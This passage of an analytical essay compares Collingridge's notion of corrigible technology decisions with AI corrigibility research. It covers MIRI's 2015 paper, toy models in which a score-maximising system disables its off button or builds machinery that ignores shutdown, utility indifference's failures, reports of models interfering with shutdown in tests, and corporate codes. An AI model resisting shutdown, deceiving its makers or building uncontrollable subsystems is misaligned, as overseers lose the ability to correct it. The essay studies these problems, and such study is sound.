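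According to Genus and Stirling, the movement's writers cite Collingridge most often when they discuss the shortage of early knowledge about a technology's effects. They then recommend anticipation, usually by exploring several possible futures with people from different disciplines. This emphasis is odd, because Collingridge had concluded that the shortage of early knowledge was the less promising half of the dilemma to work on. The movement's defenders can fairly say that imagining several futures is different from predicting one, and that it might have helped in 1925, when nobody asked what engine designers would do with cheap octane. But it still leaves open what to do about effects that no one imagines.

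The SPICE criteria have the same gap. The researchers had to describe the uses and impacts of spraying particles, but no criterion directly required them to estimate how long such a system would take to build, what share of the money its owners would spend at the start, or what it would cost to stop. These estimates need no climate forecast, and the reviewers would probably have learned more about the risk of entrenchment from them than from the balloon. Genus and Stirling similarly criticise European research policy, which they think focuses more on how to introduce a technology than on which one to choose.

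They also acknowledge that the movement has gone further than Collingridge in one respect. He never explained how people affected by a technology should get their say, and researchers have since tried many kinds of public discussion. In most of these, though, scientists, funders and companies still talk more than citizens, and the important commitments are often made elsewhere.

### American regulators and planned reviews

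In the mid-1980s Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse asked why dangerous civilian technologies had not caused a catastrophe in the United States. Their book *Averting Catastrophe* (1986) covers toxic chemicals, nuclear reactors, genetic engineering, the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. Lowrance's review of the book, *And Grappling With Its Risks*, quotes their admission that they had expected to find botched regulation and instead "discovered a surprisingly intelligent process".

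Regulators used a cautious kind of trial and error. They began with strict precautions against the worst outcome they could think of, looked for evidence about the danger, and changed the rules as they learned. Genetic engineering is the clearest example. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different species. Two years later the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, banned the riskiest experiments and required special laboratories and weakened bacteria for many others. From 1978 it relaxed these rules in steps, because tests and experience had revealed no special danger.

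In ordinary trial and error, the first error may be a disaster, and starting with strict rules guards against this. Such rules are often corrigible even when the technology is not. If they prove too strict, they delay some research, and an agency can correct that by changing a document. Relaxing a rule is also politically easier than tightening one, because the people it restricts have an incentive to point out that it is unnecessary.

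The book's optimism depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Leaded petrol injured millions of American children during the same decades, but it did so gradually, with no single event to mark the harm. Regulators who guard against explosions and epidemics may still miss harm of this kind. The absence of disasters up to 1986 may also be partly due to luck, because some of the dangers would show up only rarely.

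It is unclear whether Morone and Woodhouse took anything from Collingridge. The similarity could come from Lindblom, whose work Collingridge also drew on. Woodhouse later wrote a textbook with Lindblom.

Some laws require this kind of learning by setting a date for the next review. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, surveyed American environmental, health and safety rules for examples of this practice. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports on a conference, co-organised by Oye and Petersen, that considered similar rules for self-driving cars, synthetic biology and medicine tailored to individual patients.

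A required review date does not ensure that a decision is reviewed on time, as the American limits on air pollution show. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its limits on six common pollutants every five years. The agency set the limit for lead at 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre in 1978 and should have completed six reviews by the end of 2005. It updated its assessment of the science in the 1980s but did not change the limit until 2008, when it cut it to 0.15. By then, researchers had known for many years that much smaller amounts of lead harmed children. The EPA had less reason to hurry because lead was disappearing from petrol, but people living near smelters and battery plants were still breathing it.

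The EPA changed its limits on fine dust and soot much more often than its limit on lead, in 1987, 1997, 2006 and 2012, although it had the same legal duty to review both. It acted on lead after environmental campaigners sued it for missing its deadlines and a court ordered it to finish. Lawsuits also forced some of the reviews of dust and soot. Outsiders could use the legal deadline to make the EPA look for its mistakes, though the deadline alone did not make it do so.

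## What "corrigible" means in AI and how it compares

In Collingridge's cases, people such as lead manufacturers and generating boards resisted correction. Petrol and reactors can be hard to replace, but they can't act to prevent it. AI researchers borrowed the word "corrigible" from ordinary English because they were worried that machines might resist correction themselves. A system that can plan could in principle hide its faults or keep people away from its off switch.

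### Who chose the word

*Corrigibility*, a short paper by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), introduced the term to AI research. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and their co-author Stuart Armstrong worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. MIRI released the paper in October 2014 (*New paper*, 2014), three months before it formally appeared at a workshop in Texas.

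In May 2014 Yudkowsky asked on Facebook for help naming the idea. Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, proposed "corrigible reasoning", with a dictionary definition of corrigible as "capable of being corrected, rectified, or reformed". Yudkowsky later remembered coining the term himself, but conceded that Miles had suggested it when someone found the thread.

Neither Miles's suggestion nor the paper mentions Collingridge, and none of the paper's eight references is to his work. No link between the two uses of "corrigible" is known. The word is rare but ordinary English, so Miles and Collingridge could easily have chosen it independently.

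### What a corrigible agent has to do

Soares and his colleagues expected programmers to make mistakes in specifying an advanced system's goals. When they wrote, anyone who found a bug could simply stop the system and change it. They thought that a much more capable system might be able to interfere, so they listed four things that a corrigible agent must do:

1. It must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
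2. It must not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least tell the programmers about the breakage.
4. It must preserve their ability to correct it, even if it modifies itself or builds other systems.

They considered this important enough that failing to produce a corrigible agent would be sufficient reason to abandon a project.

Most of the paper deals with shutdown, the crudest form of correction. The researchers imagine a system with a shutdown button and a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome. The system always takes the action with the highest expected score. They wanted a formula that met five conditions: the system should shut down when someone presses the button, have no reason to prevent the press, have no reason to cause it, build other systems only if those also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise carry out its normal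 task. They chose this problem because it was small enough to treat mathematically, not because they expected anyone to fit real machines with such a button.

### Why a fixed goal is a reason to stay switched on

Suppose a warehouse system scores one point for every parcel it sorts, and 100 parcels are due this afternoon. There is a 50% chance that the programmers will switch it off at noon. The system can disable its off button, but doing so takes as long as sorting five parcels.

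The system's expected score is 50 if it leaves the button alone, but it scores 95 if it disables the button. A system that maximises its score will therefore disable the button, even though nobody designed it to fear being switched off or to want to survive. It can't sort parcels once it has been stopped, and the same reasoning applies to almost any goal that takes time to achieve.

Telling the system that its goal was a mistake does not help. The programmers may have realised that they should have rewarded careful handling instead of speed, but the system still rates any change by the number of parcels it would sort, and it would sort fewer with the new goal.

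An obvious remedy is to award points for shutting down on command. The expected scores then depend on how many:

| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Disable the button | Make sure someone presses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 95 | 0 |
| 40 | 70 | 95 | 40 |
| 100 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| 150 | 125 | 95 | 150 |

If the system is offered fewer than 90 points for being switched off, it does best by disabling the button. If it is offered more than 100, it does best by getting itself switched off, and it might do something harmful to make the programmers press the button. At exactly 100, it gains nothing by interfering. But the right number changes with circumstances. If a lorry brings another 200 parcels, leaving the button alone is worth 200 points and disabling it is worth 295, so an offer of 100 is now far too small.

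Soares and his colleagues also considered penalising deception and interference. They rejected this because the system would still benefit from deceiving people, and so would have a reason to look for methods the penalty did not cover. They wanted a system with no such incentive.

Making the system uncertain about its goal did not satisfy them either. In their example, programmers tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what that requires. The system might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people or to correct its original instruction.

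### Utility indifference and where it fails

Armstrong had proposed a technique called utility indifference, which recalculates the payment for shutting down as circumstances change. In the version that the paper analyses, the adjustment is:

*adjustment* = (expected score if nobody presses the button) − (expected score for shutting down if someone does)

If the warehouse system's expected score is 100 points from sorting and 20 from shutting down, the adjustment is 80. When the lorry arrives, the adjustment rises to 280. The system's expected total is the same whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that the system would not give up any of its normal score to change the chance that someone presses the button, and that it would shut down if someone did.

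However, the system has no reason to make sure that anything it builds will shut down too. The paper's example is a construction project in which the system writes the software for the heavy machinery. Suppose that cranes which stop on command take slightly longer to program, which costs one point, and that cranes which keep moving after a shutdown would be a disaster:

| | Score if left on | Score for shutting down | Adjustment | Total if shut down |
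|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cranes that stop | 99 | 20 | +79 | 99 |
| Cranes that keep moving | 100 | −1,000 | +1,100 | 100 |

The adjustment fully compensates the system for the disaster, so the system chooses the dangerous cranes to gain one point. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but a system using it acts as if it had false beliefs, so it may take bad gambles.

The technique also rewards a system for getting itself switched off after bad news. Suppose a system will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it does nothing, its expected score is 5. But it could build an arm that presses its shutdown button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the expected score without a press would be 10, and the adjustment gives the same 10 after a press. The system therefore builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin. A system that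 could not reach its button might instead commit itself to doing damage whenever it had bad luck, so that people would switch it off.

The researchers thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might solve the coin problem. The crane problem seemed harder, because compensating the system is central to the technique. They also could not say what "shutting down" should mean for a system halfway through putting up a building, since stopping all the machinery at once might endanger people nearby. They concluded that the problem was still far from solved.

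### Formal work since 2015

One response was to change the system's goal. In the "off-switch game", which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, a system tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. It accepts shutdown because the person's decision to switch it off is evidence that it was about to do something unwanted. *Human Control* (2023) reports that this approach met all the 2015 criteria in some toy problems, but that no algorithm had met them in general.

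*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result assumes a system that already aims at what the person wants, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It gives a method for converting any goal into one that meets four of the five conditions, with an extension for the condition about building other systems.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) objects to training methods that combine everything people want from a system into one score, because a large enough gain on the task might then outweigh obedience to the off switch. The alternative is to score safety separately and give it priority. Guarantees of this kind apply to systems that match the mathematical model. No general procedure can verify that an arbitrary system is still safe after someone has hacked it, but checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

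Other researchers have reconsidered the conditions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the button with any request to shut down and requires obedience only in specified circumstances. It also drops the rule against a system causing its own shutdown, because one whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson go further and propose systems whose goal is to be shut down.

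Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, has suggested making corrigibility a system's only goal, so that no other goal conflicts with it. He also thinks falling slightly short of this goal might be safe, because a system that is 90% corrigible may help people correct the rest. This is close to what Collingridge meant by a technology that is insensitive to error, though it would fail if the missing 10% were the part that makes the system accept correction.

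In some tests, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a way to turn any record of a model's actions into such a test.

### What Anthropic and Microsoft ask of their models

AI companies have written versions of corrigibility into the documents that describe how their models should behave. The documents use ordinary language, and the companies rely on training to produce the behaviour.

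Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its model Claude to act and why. In the chapter *Being Broadly Safe*, Anthropic asks Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight over being ethical in general. It adds that this "does not mean blind obedience", even to Anthropic. Claude may disagree, but when properly authorised people act as a check on AI, for example by telling it to stop, Claude should not actively undermine them. Anthropic limits this reasoning to the current period of AI development.

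This is a weaker demand than the one in the 2015 paper, where the preferred agents assist in their own correction. It also gives the model other values to act on. A commenter on *Claude's new constitution*, a LessWrong discussion, reports that some people prefer OpenAI's approach, which the commenter describes as making models obey orders. They fear that a model with long-term goals could more easily conclude that it should subvert human control for the greater good. Another worry is that training a model to refuse some clearly unethical corrections may make it less obedient generally. But a model that valued only obedience would help whoever controlled it do almost anything. Anthropic's compromise seems sensible, but it depends on the model's values not seriously conflicting with its acceptance of oversight.

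Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), published on 14 September, is stricter. According to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), it would require the company's own models never to resist correction or shutdown. They would have to treat any breach of the code as a failure, even if they had completed the task. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, adds that users could not override these rules, and that any other AI system to which a model delegates work must also obey shutdown instructions. This last rule is close to the condition that utility indifference failed to meet in the crane example.

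Microsoft allowed six weeks for public comment and plans to use a revised code to guide its models from 2027. The code would give Microsoft's developers a goal, but a written rule does not remove the incentives that Soares and his colleagues worried about, and tests would have to show whether training does.

### The two meanings compared

For Collingridge, corrigibility is a property of a decision, and it depends on how much time and money people need to find and correct a mistake. In AI research it is a property of an agent, and it depends on how the agent behaves when people try to correct it. Both ideas rest on the expectation that the people in charge will get something important wrong. But either the decision or the agent can be corrigible when the other is not.

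Suppose an insurance company replaces all its claims handlers with an AI agent that shuts down as soon as anyone asks. Two months later the company discovers that the agent has been rejecting valid claims, at a cost of £2 million a month. It can switch the agent off, but then nobody would handle claims. Hiring and training new staff takes nine months and costs £15 million, and the agent has to keep working in the meantime. By the formula for the heated floor, the mistake costs £37 million (£2 million × 11 + £15 million). The decision to rely on the agent was not corrigible, even though the agent itself is. If the company had tried the agent on a tenth of its claims and kept its staff, the same mistake would have cost about £0.4 million.

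Suppose researchers are testing a small model on a sealed computer, and it rewrites the program meant to shut it down. The model is not corrigible, but the researchers' decision to run it was corrigible, because they can unplug the computer and delete the model, having lost only an afternoon.

The second example works only because the model is weak and confined. In Collingridge's cases, the control cost rises as people build other things around a technology. A capable agent that resisted correction could raise the cost itself. Deceiving its makers would delay the discovery of a mistake, and disabling safety measures or building systems that ignore shutdown commands would make the remedy slower and more expensive. The four requirements of 2015 can therefore be read as ways of keeping down the quantities in Collingridge's sum. Once agents are capable enough, deploying one is unlikely to be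 a corrigible decision unless the agent is corrigible too, though the insurance company example shows that a corrigible agent doesn't guarantee a corrigible decision.

Both kinds of corrigibility also require resources. Croy asked how people could decide what to spend on corrigible decisions without knowing how often they would be wrong. Soares and his colleagues faced a similar question about how much effort an agent should put into preserving its shutdown behaviour. They could not answer "as much as possible", because the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

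The two ideas differ most over who does the correcting. A corrigible agent defers to its makers, or to whomever they authorise. Collingridge distrusted people in that position because they are often committed to what they have made and reluctant to look for its faults. If an agent had deferred to Robert Kehoe, it would have kept applying his safe limit for lead. So corrigible agents do not solve Collingridge's problem of dogmatic experts, and may make it worse if they give a few companies more power.

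### GPT-4o and the users who wanted it back

People can also make an AI model hard to withdraw, even when the model itself does nothing to prevent it. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others were attached to its warm manner and described the change as losing a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back.

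GPT-4o was as easy to switch off as any other program, but in little more than a year its users had adjusted to it, which is what Collingridge meant by entrenchment. The episode is a mild example, because OpenAI was replacing a product, not responding to an emergency, and might have kept to its decision if it had thought the model dangerous. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, when by its own account only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. As with leaded petrol, removal became easier once most people had moved to something else.

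Withdrawing GPT-4o was itself a corrigible decision. OpenAI learned within hours that it had misjudged its users, and it could restore the model almost at once because it still had the software and the computers to run it.

### Collingridge in writing about AI policy

Writers on AI policy mostly cite Collingridge for the dilemma. Shen (2026), a law professor in Shanghai, argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma’s Policy Dimension* that AI makes it worse because developers replace versions quickly, it is hard to see how the systems work, they spread across many sectors, and one failure can lead to others. Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025) also stress AI's opacity and its risks to whole systems in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, and conclude that general legal principles are not enough and that AI needs its own rules.

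Others doubt that the dilemma should have so much influence. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* argues against using it as a reason to be pessimistic about regulation. Edward Parson's classification of risks suggests that regulation is also difficult because "AI" covers so many things that a rule aimed at all of them will fit few of them well.

The first half of the dilemma, that nobody knows the harms early on, fits AI only loosely. Soares and his colleagues described how a system might resist shutdown, doing so years before anyone had built one that could. As with lead in 1925, people could name the danger long before they could agree on its size, and that uncertainty was still enough to keep governments from acting.

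The second half fits some decisions about AI much better than others. The speed that worries Shen gives regulators less time, but it can also make mistakes easier to correct. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, only days after releasing it. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, cannot recall the copies. Offering a model as a service and publishing its weights could therefore have very different control costs, even if the model is the same. A government would miss this difference if it asked only whether "AI" is still controllable, without asking Collingridge's questions about response time and control cost.

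### Data centres and the four signs

The computers that run AI models are less flexible than the software. A large data centre usually takes a year or more to build, and a new grid connection can take considerably longer. This lead time is long for the computer industry but short compared with a reactor's. The unit size is fairly small in principle, because the owner can fill one hall with machines before ordering the next. Capital intensity is high, since most of the money is spent on chips and buildings before any customer pays. Data centres also need special infrastructure, such as cooling plant and extra power supplies. Other industries could use some of the electricity, but they have little use for the most specialised chips.

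By these signs, a data centre falls between a solar farm and a nuclear power station. Chips also become outdated within several years, so owners regularly get a chance to stop buying them.

Long contracts can take those chances away. AI developers, including Anthropic, have committed to spending very large sums on computing, and how much of that spending they could avoid depends on the terms of each contract. A company with commitments on this scale needs customers to depend on its models for years. The more they do, the harder it will be for anyone to withdraw a model, even if the model itself does not resist being shut down.
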